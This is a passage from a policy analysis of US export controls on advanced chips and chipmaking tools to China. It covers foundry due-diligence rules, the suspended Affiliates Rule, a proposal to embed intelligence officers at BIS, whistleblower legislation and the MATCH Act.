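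The rule therefore relies on facts that are easier to check. A foundry knows which process it is using, and it can work out the number of transistors together with the packaging company. If a logic chip uses a process of 16 or 14 nm or below, BIS now presumes that it is a restricted data-centre chip, which needs a licence. The presumption doesn't apply in three situations, which Mondaq's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* summarises:

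- BIS has approved or authorised the designer, and the designer attests that the chip is below the limits.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, and verifies the transistor count.
- A packaging company approved by BIS verifies the count.

The basic limit is 30 billion transistors. By the estimate above, a 910B die would be well over it, so the rule would probably have caught Sophgo's order, which the old warning sign missed.

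BIS at first automatically authorised designers based in Taiwan and in many partner countries if they had no Chinese parent and gave the foundry information to pass on to BIS. Since 13 April 2026 they have also had to apply for approval, and they lose their authorised status 180 days after applying. Foundries report on these customers every quarter, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*. These reports give BIS regular information about new customers without an informant or a teardown, though they still depend on what the designers disclose.

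### The rule of 19 November 2026

The 2025 rule still let an unapproved designer order chips if someone verified that the chips had a low transistor count. A Chinese company could set up a subsidiary in Southeast Asia, divide an AI processor into smaller chips below the limit, and have a Korean or Taiwanese foundry make them. BIS closed this route in November 2026 (이, 2026, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*).

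| Rules in force from | Starting point for a 7 nm logic chip | What a Chinese designer without BIS approval could do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Licence needed only if the chip is above the limits | Tell the foundry that the chip is below them |
| January 2025 | Licence presumed necessary | Have the foundry or an approved packager verify a low transistor count |
| November 2026 | Licence presumed necessary | Get approval or a licence from BIS |

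The new restriction also applies to designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, and to those with a parent company there. Small designers without approval had been the main users of the transistor count, so some honest ones will now have to wait for BIS approval. Korean foundries and packaging companies could lose orders as a result.

Most of the November rule deals with chips that never enter China. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. The limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s and applies to the combined total of linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting chips between them. Data centres that already provide such access have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

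In this case BIS did lack authority, at least on its own reading of the rules. It said in 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS later changed the rule without a new law from Congress, so the gap had lasted partly because the agency left it open. Morrison Foerster considers some of the agency's current statements about the legality of earlier data-centre deals contestable.

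The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

An investigation in Singapore suggests that BIS can find suspicious buyers without outside help. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that Commerce's own monitoring had led it to investigate the Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024 for possible chip diversion. Commerce did not ask Nvidia for sales records until May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. If the suspicions prove correct, BIS failed for months to act on information it already had.

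The new licence requirement for chips going to the five countries exempts American companies that meet reporting requirements. The Straits Times reported on 1 December in *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) that Malaysia accepts the rule for American firms but rejects limits on investors from other countries. The licence requirement falls mainly on non-American companies, so Malaysia is objecting to its most important part. BIS has warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

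## Two controls withdrawn during trade talks in 2025

In 2025 BIS twice restricted a broad class of Chinese buyers without waiting for any of them to break a rule. The first measure stopped sales of chip-design software to all of China. The second, the Affiliates Rule, extended the Entity List to firms at least half owned by companies already on it. BIS withdrew each measure after about six weeks, during trade talks with China, which controls much of the supply of the rare earth metals that carmakers and chipmakers depend on.

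### Forty days without design software

Engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to arrange the billions of transistors on a chip and to check the design before a factory makes it. The American companies Synopsys and Cadence and the German company Siemens control more than 70 percent of the Chinese EDA market, according to a Reuters figure in Schnitger Corp's *US government tells vendors to stop selling EDA in China* (2025). Caixin Global (2025) put that market at about $3.75 billion in 2024, so the three firms' share was worth at least $2.6 billion that year.

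On 23 May 2025 BIS told Cadence by letter that it now needed a licence to supply EDA software or technology if any party to the deal was in China, or was a Chinese military user anywhere. Siemens said the government informed it of the new controls the same day. Synopsys (2025), a direct competitor of both, received its letter on 29 May and suspended its financial guidance. It had been free to sell for almost a week after the other two were restricted. By 29 May customers in mainland China could no longer download Cadence's software or Siemens's Calibre, but they could still get Synopsys's software.

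The letters cited the usual test, an "unacceptable risk" that the software would reach the Chinese military, but it was less usual to treat every company in China as a risk. Kirkland's *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach*, a law firm's note to clients, calls this a novel use of such letters, though it notes that BIS had restricted Nvidia's H20 chips for all of China a month earlier.

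Chinese designers could keep using software they had already installed, but without updates, patches or other services. Such a ban does little harm in its first weeks and more the longer it lasts. BIS rescinded the letters with immediate effect on 2 July, 40 days after the first one, according to a Cadence filing quoted by TipRanks. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that BIS also lifted similar restrictions on energy companies.

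The military risk probably didn't change much in 40 days. Kirkland had linked the letters to the talks over rare earths, and noted that the administration might retract them if relations improved. After the reversal, the consultancy Trivium China (2025) wrote that keeping the ban would have been disproportionately disruptive, and that it had therefore looked like a tactic to force progress in the talks. If so, the finding of "unacceptable risk" was mostly a legal formality. Alternatively, officials may have thought the risk was real but worth accepting for what China offered in return. Synopsys gave no reason for the change when it announced that the restrictions were over.

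### Unlisted subsidiaries and the wafer bridge

The Affiliates Rule addressed a much older weakness, the Entity List's reliance on names. Until September 2025, BIS used a "legally distinct" standard for a listed company's affiliates. Restrictions on the company also covered its branches in the same country, because a branch is not a separate legal entity, but they did not cover a separately registered subsidiary, even a wholly owned one, unless BIS listed it too.

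A listed company could therefore set up a new firm and keep buying through it. BIS wrote in *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) that it had often issued further rules to list such firms, and that their owners could always create more.

Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had described a physical version of this problem a year earlier. His letter to BIS, in the committee's *McCaul Demands Commerce's BIS Verify SMIC is Not Violating U.S. Export Controls* (2024), concerns two SMIC plants joined by a "wafer bridge", which lets the company easily move wafers between them. SMIC South has the company's most advanced production line, and BIS reviews license applications for exports there with a presumption of denial. The other plant faces far fewer restrictions, so BIS could refuse to let an American company supply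 SMIC South and then approve the same goods for the other plant.

McCaul doubted that BIS was checking where the goods ended up. China restricts inspections, and he argued that Chinese law lets the government compel a company to hand over any item, whatever its American licence says. He cited 2021 data showing that BIS had approved $40 billion of exports to SMIC in six months and denied less than 1 percent of licence applications. Actual exports were probably much smaller, because a licence sets a maximum. He wanted BIS to inspect every SMIC site at once, and to pause all of the company's licences if Beijing did not agree to a full audit.

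He overstated the evidence in calling SMIC South's 7 nm chips a "smoking gun" for violations, because the plant could also have made them on Dutch and Japanese machines that US rules did not cover. But the bridge did make it very hard to enforce different terms for the two plants.

The Affiliates Rule would have solved only part of this. Under the rule, a company takes on its owners' restrictions but not those of a sister company. A plant owned by SMIC would therefore get SMIC's own terms, which are lenient for equipment used to make older chips, rather than the stricter terms of SMIC South. To deal with the wafer bridge, BIS would have to tighten the terms for the second plant directly.

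### How the 50 percent test works

BIS illustrates the rule with four imaginary companies:

- Company A is on the Entity List. Exporters need a licence to send it anything under US rules, and BIS presumes denial. A owns 35 percent of Company C.
- Company B is on the list with milder terms. Exporters need a licence only for items on the control list, and BIS decides case by case. B owns 15 percent of C.
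- Company C is not on the list. But 35 + 15 = 50, so the rule applies to C, on A's stricter terms. The result would be the same if A held the 15 percent and B the 35.
- Company D is not on the list either. C owns 50 percent of D, so D gets the same terms as C.

The rule covers even firms in which A and B's combined indirect share is well below 50 percent. Together they own only a quarter of D (0.5 × 0.5) and would own an eighth of a firm half owned by D, but the rule would still apply to both. Adding more layers of subsidiaries doesn't weaken the restriction.

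If A sold 1 percent of C to an unlisted buyer, listed owners' combined stake in C would fall to 49 percent, and both C and D would escape the automatic restriction. BIS could still list C by name, and it told exporters to treat a listed owner's significant minority stake as a red flag.

The test came from the Treasury's sanctions programmes, so many exporters already knew it. But the rule shifted part of the work of identifying restricted buyers from BIS to exporters. They could no longer rely on the government's screening list to name every restricted buyer, and had to find out who owned their customers. They could be liable for honest mistakes. Exporters that could not determine a listed company's stake in a customer had to resolve the question, apply for a licence or find an exception.

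BIS expected the whole rule to add about 245 licence applications a year. That is surprisingly few, though exporters facing a presumption of denial may not bother to apply.

The rule also depended on BIS listing the right parent company. It would not have applied to Honor after Huawei sold it to unlisted owners. It would have applied to CXMT and Hua Hong, which were not listed themselves, only if listed companies owned at least half of each.

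### Suspended for a year, then for two more months

The rule took effect on 29 September 2025, the day before BIS published it, but exempted some transactions for 60 days. On 9 October China announced new restrictions on rare-earth exports. Three weeks later, as Presidents Trump and Xi reached a trade deal in South Korea, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on Fox Business that the United States would suspend the rule for a year. Kharon reported that China would suspend its rare-earth licensing regime in return. The law firm ArentFox Schiff called the experience "whiplash" and noted that the news had not come from BIS.

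BIS carried out the deal through its *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025). The suspension began on 10 November, after the expanded controls had been in force for 42 days. BIS wrote the restrictions back into the regulations with effect from 10 November 2026, so they would return automatically. In its *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), Miller Chevalier was still telling exporters in the summer of 2026 to use the pause to prepare.

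On 23 September 2026 Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, and announced that the two countries would extend their trade truce until 10 January 2027, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). BIS extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule on 9 November, the last day of the original suspension, in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) reported that China extended its export-control waivers for certain critical minerals to the same January date. The Affiliates Rule is therefore still suspended in December 2026 and will return in January unless BIS extends the suspension again.

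By then the pause will have lasted 14 months, much longer than the notice Chinese companies had before the HBM rule, and they could use the pause in a similar way. A listed company can buy through its subsidiaries while the old standard applies, or reduce its stake in them to below 50 percent before the new one returns. There is no public evidence of how many have done so.

### The trade for rare earths

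The administration's case rests on how much damage China could do. In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for several rare-earth materials, and the resulting shortages threatened factory production in the United States and Europe, according to *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026). The October restrictions threatened to make the shortages worse.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) presented the deal as good for both economic strength and national security. China agreed to effectively eliminate its current and proposed controls on rare earths and other critical minerals, stop the flow of chemicals used to make fentanyl, and end its retaliation against American chipmakers. A factory without rare-earth magnets may have to stop within weeks, while the benefits of restricting subsidiaries build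 up slowly. The United States could also bring back the subsidiary rule if China broke its promises.

BIS itself had made the best argument against this concession. In September 2025, after consulting four other departments, it wrote that the old standard was "not sufficient to adequately protect U.S. national security or foreign policy interests". Six weeks later it restored that standard. BIS promised in the suspension notice to keep evaluating the security interests involved, but neither that notice nor the extension a year later explains why the risk had become acceptable. BIS issued both without asking for comments, under the same exemption that lets it impose controls quickly.

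BIS again has to list subsidiaries one at a time because the old standard is back. It added 143 entities to the list between March and October 2025 and none in the first half of 2026, by Miller Chevalier's count. The truce may be one reason for the drop. Staff turnover and a long government shutdown also slowed the agency's work, so the figures don't prove that officials held back to protect the talks.

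Miller Chevalier sees a broader shift in this period from using export controls mainly for national security to using them as a tool of foreign policy. That could weaken later controls too, because if Beijing expects Washington to trade new restrictions away, it has a good reason to answer each one with a threat. China announced its October measures ten days after the Affiliates Rule took effect. If they were a response to it, the United States gave up the rule partly to remove a threat the rule had provoked. The White House could reply that the deal also covered China's April controls, which came before either American measure.

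In *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Ma (2026) quotes Chinese experts who urge Washington to stop using new restrictions as bargaining leverage. Beijing used its rare-earth controls in much the same way.

Washington has kept the HBM controls in force, even though Beijing asked it to relax them in 2025. BIS also sent the Hua Hong letters during the truce, and it released its rule on remote access to AI chips four days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Both of the measures BIS withdrew in 2025 were only weeks old, so few companies had adjusted to them and reversing them was easy. But there are too few cases to assume that older controls are safe from withdrawal.

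The Treasury's role in export controls affects what BIS could do with the wider legal powers that some proposals would give it. The Treasury secretary negotiates the trade truce with China and announced the suspension of the Affiliates Rule, and his department helped write the remote-access rule that BIS issued in November. Wider powers would let BIS restrict more buyers sooner, but BIS still could not keep a restriction that the President wanted to trade away. Only a control that Congress had written into law would be harder to bargain away.

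The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Scott Kennedy of CSIS told Ganglani that the main issue was now what it would take to extend the truce beyond January, and that the two sides might negotiate up to the deadline.

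## The proposal to put intelligence officers inside BIS

BIS can already restrict a sale because of a risk, without proof of a violation, but it often doesn't learn of the risk in time. In *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement With Intelligence*, Christian Chung (2025), a former US intelligence officer, proposes that people from the CIA and other intelligence agencies work alongside BIS's enforcement staff every day. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had also called for BIS and the intelligence agencies to work together, but Chung objects that it says little about how, and he tries to fill in the details.

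### Ten officers and a joint cell

When Chung wrote, BIS got much of its intelligence piecemeal, in emails, briefing books and phone calls, or in assessments written after a violation. Its Office of Enforcement Analysis also uses secret sources, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Export Enforcement (EE)*, and its Information Triage Unit reviews what the government knows about foreign buyers. Chung thinks these units are too small and underused. Intelligence officers join BIS investigators on particular cases, but only temporarily.

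Under the proposal, BIS would start with about ten officers on loan from teams that already follow chip smuggling at the CIA, the National Security Agency, the agency that analyses satellite images and the Treasury's financial intelligence office. They would map smuggling routes, expose shell companies and track buyers with ties to China's security services. The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, could lend them secure rooms and computer networks until BIS has enough of its own.

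The officers could work in a joint cell at the Export Enforcement Coordination Center. The cell would have its own teams for choosing targets and vetting buyers. Agencies have mostly used the centre to keep their investigations from interfering with one another. It is administratively part of the Department of Homeland Security, so officers placed there would not strictly be inside BIS.

The 2010 executive order that created the centre already makes it a conduit between law enforcement and the intelligence agencies, and encourages departments to send staff there without asking for reimbursement. The government has therefore had the legal basis for much of Chung's plan for sixteen years, but has lacked the will to use it or has not made it a priority.

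Chung also wants intelligence officers to continually add firms connected to the Chinese government to BIS's Unverified List, without waiting for a failed check. BIS would probably have to change its regulations to list companies on that basis. The effect might also be small, because Chung himself says adversaries can easily game the statements that listed buyers have to sign.

Intelligence agencies would also release sanitised intelligence to help sellers recognise suspicious orders. A warning might describe how shell companies tend to choose their names, or which cities smugglers use as hubs. This could help in a case like the hypothetical Plant X, where the seller has no reason to doubt its customer. Sellers would also find it harder to plead ignorance later.

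Chung proposes that the US regularly exchange intelligence with its allies the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Governments are sometimes more willing to share information about smuggling through intelligence channels than in public, which might provoke China to retaliate. He cites the Cold War committee through which Western governments coordinated export controls on the Soviet bloc.

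Another idea is to have a team play the part of a Chinese buyer looking for ways around a rule. Gregory Allen of CSIS gave Congress a good example of what such a team might find. In October 2022 BIS barred sales of Nvidia's H100 to China but failed to anticipate that Nvidia could quickly design a slightly weaker chip, the H800, that was legal to sell. According to Export Compliance Daily, BIS didn't close the gap until October 2023, and Chinese companies bought large numbers of H800s in the meantime. But BIS didn't need secret intelligence to foresee the H800, because a chip engineer could have predicted it by reading the rule.

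### What it would cost

Chung says the first ten officers would need only agreements between agency heads, with no new law or budget. Released warnings and exchanges with allies don't obviously need a law either. He does want clearer legal guidance on the rule that the US government may not spy on companies to benefit their competitors. Intelligence agencies worry that work on export controls could come too close to that. For instance, officers might learn which Japanese machines a Chinese plant planned to buy, which would be useful to an American toolmaker.

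BIS's enforcement unit had $122 million and 299 positions in fiscal year 2026, or about $400,000 per position. At that rate, ten intelligence officers would cost roughly $4 million a year, which the agencies that sent them would pay. A permanent intelligence presence would cost more because BIS would need its own secure offices and classified networks.

BIS has been asking Congress for far more than that. (The US fiscal year begins in October of the year before.)

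| Fiscal year | Requested for BIS | Approved by Congress |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | | $191 million |
| 2026 | $303 million and 830 positions | $235 million |
| 2027 | $450 million and 1,077 positions | Undecided |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made its 2026 request in the *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025) reported that a House bill would have granted all of it. BIS ultimately got about two fifths of the requested increase. For 2027, a House bill again offers the full amount, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*.

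BIS will probably wait months for that money. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) proposed in December 2026 to extend temporary funding until 19 March 2027, and the full-year budgets attached to it do not include one for the Commerce Department. Temporary funding normally continues at about the previous year's level, so BIS would spend almost half of fiscal year 2027 without most of the staff it asked for.

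Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* that his enforcement officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. He wanted to expand the enforcement unit from 299 to 669 positions and the number of officials stationed abroad from 25 to 65. Allen had similarly complained in April 2025 that BIS's budget had fallen in real terms since Russia's invasion of Ukraine while its job had become "massively harder".

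The new positions are mainly for investigating violations. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* lists 290 additional agents and 57 positions for finding new leads or prosecuting cases. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee that the agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Fines are a poor measure of prevention, because BIS has no one to fine when it stops a dangerous but legal sale.

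### Paying for tips

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay company insiders and others who know about violations for information. The Senate passed the bill on 20 May 2026, and its text appears in the Congressional Record's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2026). A month earlier, a House committee had approved its own version by 43 votes to 1, according to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025).

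Under the Senate text, a person whose original information leads to a fine would get 10 to 30 percent of what the government collects. Foreigners could also claim, which matters because most violations happen abroad. BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a report is credible and, if so, open an investigation. Informants could report anonymously at first, but would have to swear to their information to be paid. The bill would also protect them from retaliation by their employers.

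An informant in the Applied Materials case would have earned a reward of between $25 million and $76 million. IAPS's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, a brief from a think tank that supports the bill, gives the example of a $1 billion fine for TSMC over Huawei's dies, which could have produced a $300 million reward. It also cites a case from March 2025 in which an anonymous tip led Singapore to arrest three people over $390 million of AI servers.

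The bill would help less with prevention. A tip about goods that are about to leave might still earn a reward, because BIS can fine a company for an attempted violation. But the 60-day review is too slow for a machine that ships in three weeks, unless BIS moves faster. Someone who warned BIS about a legal sale to Plant X would get nothing, because a letter stopping the sale involves no fine.

The Senate text also generally denies rewards to people who learn of a violation through compliance work, unless they first tell their company and then wait 120 days. Compliance staff knew about Applied's Korean route from the start. If one of them had reported it to the company on the day of the first shipment, the wait would have ended in July 2021, with well over half of the machines still to be shipped. The text makes an exception for conduct likely to cause "significant financial harm", but not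 for harm to national security, even though the bill's findings describe export violations as a threat to it.

IAPS accepts that more tips could overwhelm an agency that already has too many, but argues that insiders would provide better ones, with documents and context. It also worries that letting BIS spend the money on general enforcement would give the agency a financial reason to seek unjust fines. The Senate text allows such spending once BIS has paid all outstanding rewards.

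### Bills to bring intelligence into Commerce

Congress has considered this kind of cooperation before. The U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 117-546*, on an intelligence bill for fiscal year 2023, lists a section on collaboration with the Commerce Department against "foreign commercial threats". The U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which the intelligence committee sent to the full Senate in May, goes further in two places.

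Section 606 would set up an intelligence office inside the Commerce Department by January 2028. The Director of National Intelligence would choose its head, and the Commerce Secretary would choose the deputy. The office would have to get relevant intelligence to the right officials "without delay", which is close to what Chung wants. But it would be in the Secretary's office, outside BIS, and its main job would be counterintelligence, or protecting against foreign spies. The U.S. Code already provides for a similar office, the *Intelligence Community Counterintelligence Office at the Department of Agriculture*, so the idea does not come specifically from the debate about chips.

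Section 709 would require the Director of National Intelligence to send a written risk assessment to the President and the intelligence committees of Congress at least 90 days before Commerce granted a licence for AI technology. The definition of AI technology includes chipmaking equipment and everything under 3A090, so it covers both EUV machines and HBM. For BIS to approve an application within its usual 90 days, the Director would have to send the assessment on the day the application arrived.

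This would slow approvals but would not help BIS catch a sale that needs no licence. The requirement would apply only to approvals, so BIS could refuse a licence or send a letter stopping a sale without an assessment. Neither section would change the "unacceptable risk" test for letters.

Both sections could soon become law if negotiators kept them in the annual defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the bill's text on 8 December. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) devotes one of its nine divisions to intelligence. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), the House bill also includes three bills on chip exports, none of which is the whistleblower bill. The same source cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track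 to pass the new controls within days.

As introduced, one of those bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would let Congress block licences for advanced chips going to China. That would also change the approval process, but by giving more power to Congress rather than to BIS.

BIS has not announced a group of intelligence officers like the one Chung proposed. It did adopt one measure he supported, the Affiliates Rule, five days after he published his article, but later suspended it during the trade talks.

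### Does the argument hold?

The argument for acting on intelligence can be put as three premises:

1. A delivery can do harm that nobody can undo afterwards.
2. Intelligence can identify such a delivery before it happens.
3. BIS can act on that intelligence without making too many mistakes.

If all three are true, BIS loses something important whenever it waits for proof of a violation.

The argument for speed is strongest for chips and memory, where harm is hardest to undo because the goods work for years without any help from the seller. Huawei still has the dies that TSMC made for it, and it could keep using its stockpile of HBM long after the December 2024 rule. A fine doesn't recover either one. Chipmaking machines need spare parts and maintenance, so a government can make them less useful after they arrive, and design software loses value without updates.

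The evidence that intelligence officers would have warned BIS earlier is weaker. A private company, TechInsights, discovered TSMC's dies. In the Applied case, BIS had useful clues in its own licence files. Reuters reported the HBM stockpiling more than three months before BIS acted. Commerce suspected Megaspeed for months before it asked Nvidia for sales records. In some of these cases the government had the information and was slow to use it, and in others it could have found out without intelligence officers.

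Chung takes his main examples from other fields, such as the Treasury's work against terrorist financing after 2001 and the release of American intelligence before Russia invaded Ukraine. He does not describe a chip shipment that his proposed officers would have stopped. But successful intelligence work often stays secret, so the public cases probably understate what it can do. The Hua Hong letters may have been such a success, although Reuters had reported Hua Hong's 7 nm plans the month before.

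Intelligence officers might be most useful for sorting leads, because Kessler's staff already have more than they can follow up. Ten people with access to secret sources would help more by identifying the five shell companies that matter than by supplying another thousand names. If they mainly produced new leads, they would add to the backlog.

#### How many mistakes are tolerable

Even good intelligence will produce many false alarms if few buyers are doing anything wrong. Suppose 1,000 Chinese companies buy a certain kind of machine, and 20 of them secretly plan to use it for advanced chips. Analysts identify 80 percent of those 20 and wrongly suspect only 2 percent of the rest. (These numbers are invented.)

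- Rightly suspected: 20 × 0.8 = 16
- Wrongly suspected: 980 × 0.02 ≈ 20

More than half of the suspects are innocent, although the analysts were right about 98 percent of the innocent companies.

BIS might still be right to stop all 36 sales. Let p be the chance that a suspect is guilty, H the harm of letting a bad sale through and C the cost of stopping an innocent one. Stopping the sale makes sense if

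p × H > (1 − p) × C, or p > C ÷ (C + H)

Here the probability p that a sale is bad is 16 ÷ 36, or 44 percent. If a bad sale does ten times as much harm as a mistaken halt, BIS should halt a sale whenever p is above 1 ÷ 11, or 9 percent, so it should halt these. If the two do equal harm, BIS should halt a sale only when p is above 50 percent, so it should let these go ahead.

The harm from a mistake depends largely on how long it lasts. Holding a machine for a month while officials check the buyer is an inconvenience, but putting an innocent company on the Entity List could ruin its business, because removal takes a unanimous vote. So the argument supports short holds on weak evidence much better than long restrictions. BIS can use a letter as a short hold, but nothing requires it to withdraw the letter after a month, and Chung does not propose a time limit.

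Nobody outside the government knows BIS's real error rate. BIS may not know it either, because after stopping a sale it can rarely find out what the buyer would have done with the goods.

### Objections

Secret evidence makes mistakes hard to correct. A Chinese factory that appears in an intelligence report by mistake, perhaps because its name resembles another company's, can't point out the error if it never sees the report. Courts offer little help, since the law exempts most BIS decisions from ordinary review. Supporters of the plan can reply, probably correctly, that BIS already acts on secret reports and that trained analysts working beside its staff would make fewer mistakes than officials who get a summary by email. But the company would still have no way to answer. An automatic expiry date for letters, or review by officials who did not make the original decision, would do more to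 correct mistakes.

Oversight by Congress is a partial substitute for the courts. Section 709 would let the intelligence committees see the evidence regularly, but only when BIS wanted to approve something, so it would not help a company that BIS had wrongly restricted.

#### Companies and allies

Early action also reduces American companies' sales. Chung responds that better intelligence would let BIS target only buyers with links to the Chinese military or security services. That works if the problem lies with a few buyers, but it works less well for chipmaking equipment, because a plant can start with ordinary chips and later move to advanced ones, as Huali seems to have planned.

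If BIS sends more letters, it will also get more licence applications, and an honest exporter may lose its customer while waiting for an answer. The law firm Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* criticises the 2027 budget request for spending almost all of the increase on enforcement and little on help with licences. BIS has asked for 38 more engineers and technical experts to assess products, but Kessler describes their work mainly as support for enforcement.

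Companies may also become reluctant to share information with BIS if they think intelligence officers will read it. Chung takes this objection seriously because BIS depends on companies to report their own violations, as Bosch did. He suggests keeping compliance reports away from the staff who assign tasks to intelligence agencies, and having inspectors general check that nobody misuses company data. He also says officials should make clear that the officers are there to watch foreign smugglers.

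These safeguards would limit what the cell could find. TSMC had Sophgo's order, and an intelligence agency might have known something about Sophgo, but somebody had to connect the two. Strictly separating company data from intelligence would prevent anyone in the cell from comparing a foundry's customer reports with secret information, but loosening that separation would give companies a reason to disclose less. One compromise would let cleared BIS staff see both but keep company data from going back to the intelligence agencies. Chung doesn't go into this much detail.

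The proposal is also limited because BIS can learn about a Dutch or Japanese sale and still have no practical way to stop it. Allen told Congress that using the foreign direct product rule against allies' tools would be "incredibly imposing" and could lead allies to replace American parts. Sharing intelligence is gentler and might persuade a government that already has the power to act. But a Dutch minister who believes an American report may still lack the legal grounds to block the sale, or may not want to lose the business. A government that knows Washington has traded controls away before may also find the intelligence less convincing.

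#### Political use

The same powers would let an administration restrict a company for reasons largely unrelated to security, as BIS may have done with its chip-design letters in 2025. Having intelligence officers inside BIS might make a future finding of "unacceptable risk" look better supported than it is.

Intelligence officers inside BIS could also make misuse harder. If analysts write that a buyer is harmless, officials who want to restrict it anyway will find that harder to justify. The same applies if analysts write that a sale is dangerous and officials want to allow it. This only works if someone outside the administration can read what the analysts wrote, because the President appoints the heads of both BIS and the intelligence agencies.

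Chung blames a different conflict for the government's slowness. The Commerce Department has to promote American exports as well as restrict them, and he says its trade-promotion side regularly resists broad controls. More precise intelligence might ease this tension, but it would not have preserved the Affiliates Rule, because the White House gave up the rule in exchange for rare earths.

### Relaxing controls as China catches up

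Parts of the chip industry want the opposite kind of flexibility. They argue that BIS should let American companies sell better chips to China as Chinese companies learn to make better ones. This is an application of "foreign availability," the old idea in export policy that a control does little good if the buyer can get the same thing elsewhere. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has also argued many times that sales would pay for American research and keep Chinese programmers using American technology.

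BIS moved in this direction in January 2026, when it replaced the presumption of denial for sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China with case-by-case review. Among other conditions, the policy caps sales to China relative to sales in the United States and requires an independent laboratory to test the chips.

The H200 is well beyond what China can make. It does arithmetic as fast as an H100, about twice as fast as Huawei's newest accelerator, and its memory is more than 40 percent faster than the H100's. A policy of only matching Chinese progress would have allowed sales of a weaker chip. To justify selling the H200 to China, supporters must also argue that the sales keep Chinese customers dependent on American technology, which is much harder to test.

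Each H200 also contains six stacks of HBM3E. If China bought 100,000 H200s, it would get 600,000 stacks, between a third and a half of what CXMT can probably make in 2026 at its reported yields. The stacks would come attached to American processors, so they would not help Huawei build its own chips, but Chinese AI companies would have much more fast memory.

Foreign availability gives little reason to relax the controls on EUV machines and loose HBM. China has not built an EUV machine that a factory could use, and most of CXMT's HBM3E stacks still fail. If CXMT's yields improved a lot, the argument for relaxing the controls would become stronger for older HBM first.

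Looser export limits would make Chung's proposal more useful. Any chip found in China is suspicious if BIS refuses all sales of it there, but once BIS approves some buyers, it has to know whether the chips stay with them. Chung made this point about the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that the administration allowed back into China in 2025. He added that closer monitoring could not fully offset the risk of selling more chips.

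By November 2026, several people in Washington wanted tighter chip controls instead. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi called for them before the end of the year, along with an investigation into Nvidia, according to EconoTimes' *US lawmaker seeks tighter chip export controls over Nvidia concerns* (2026). Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, accused Washington of "aggressively protecting loopholes for China to exploit". They appealed to Congress because BIS can loosen its licensing policy as easily as it can tighten it, and the January change needed no new law.

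## The MATCH Act: fixing equipment controls in law

Congress is close to taking some of these decisions away from BIS. The MATCH Act would write controls on chipmaking equipment into law and extend them to Dutch and Japanese machines if those countries don't adopt equivalent rules. It is part of the annual defence bill that a senior House Republican released on 8 December 2026. According to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), the bill was due before the House Rules Committee the next day and would then go to both chambers for final votes.

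### The original bill

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 2 April, with five Republican and five Democratic cosponsors. The Senate version also has sponsors from both parties, including Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group linked to the think tank FDD.

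The original bill had two main restrictions. The first banned certain equipment for every buyer in China. It covered all immersion DUV machines, tools for making through-silicon vias, cryogenic etchers (which cut deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures) and tools that deposit cobalt. Performance limits such as alignment error would no longer matter for these tools.

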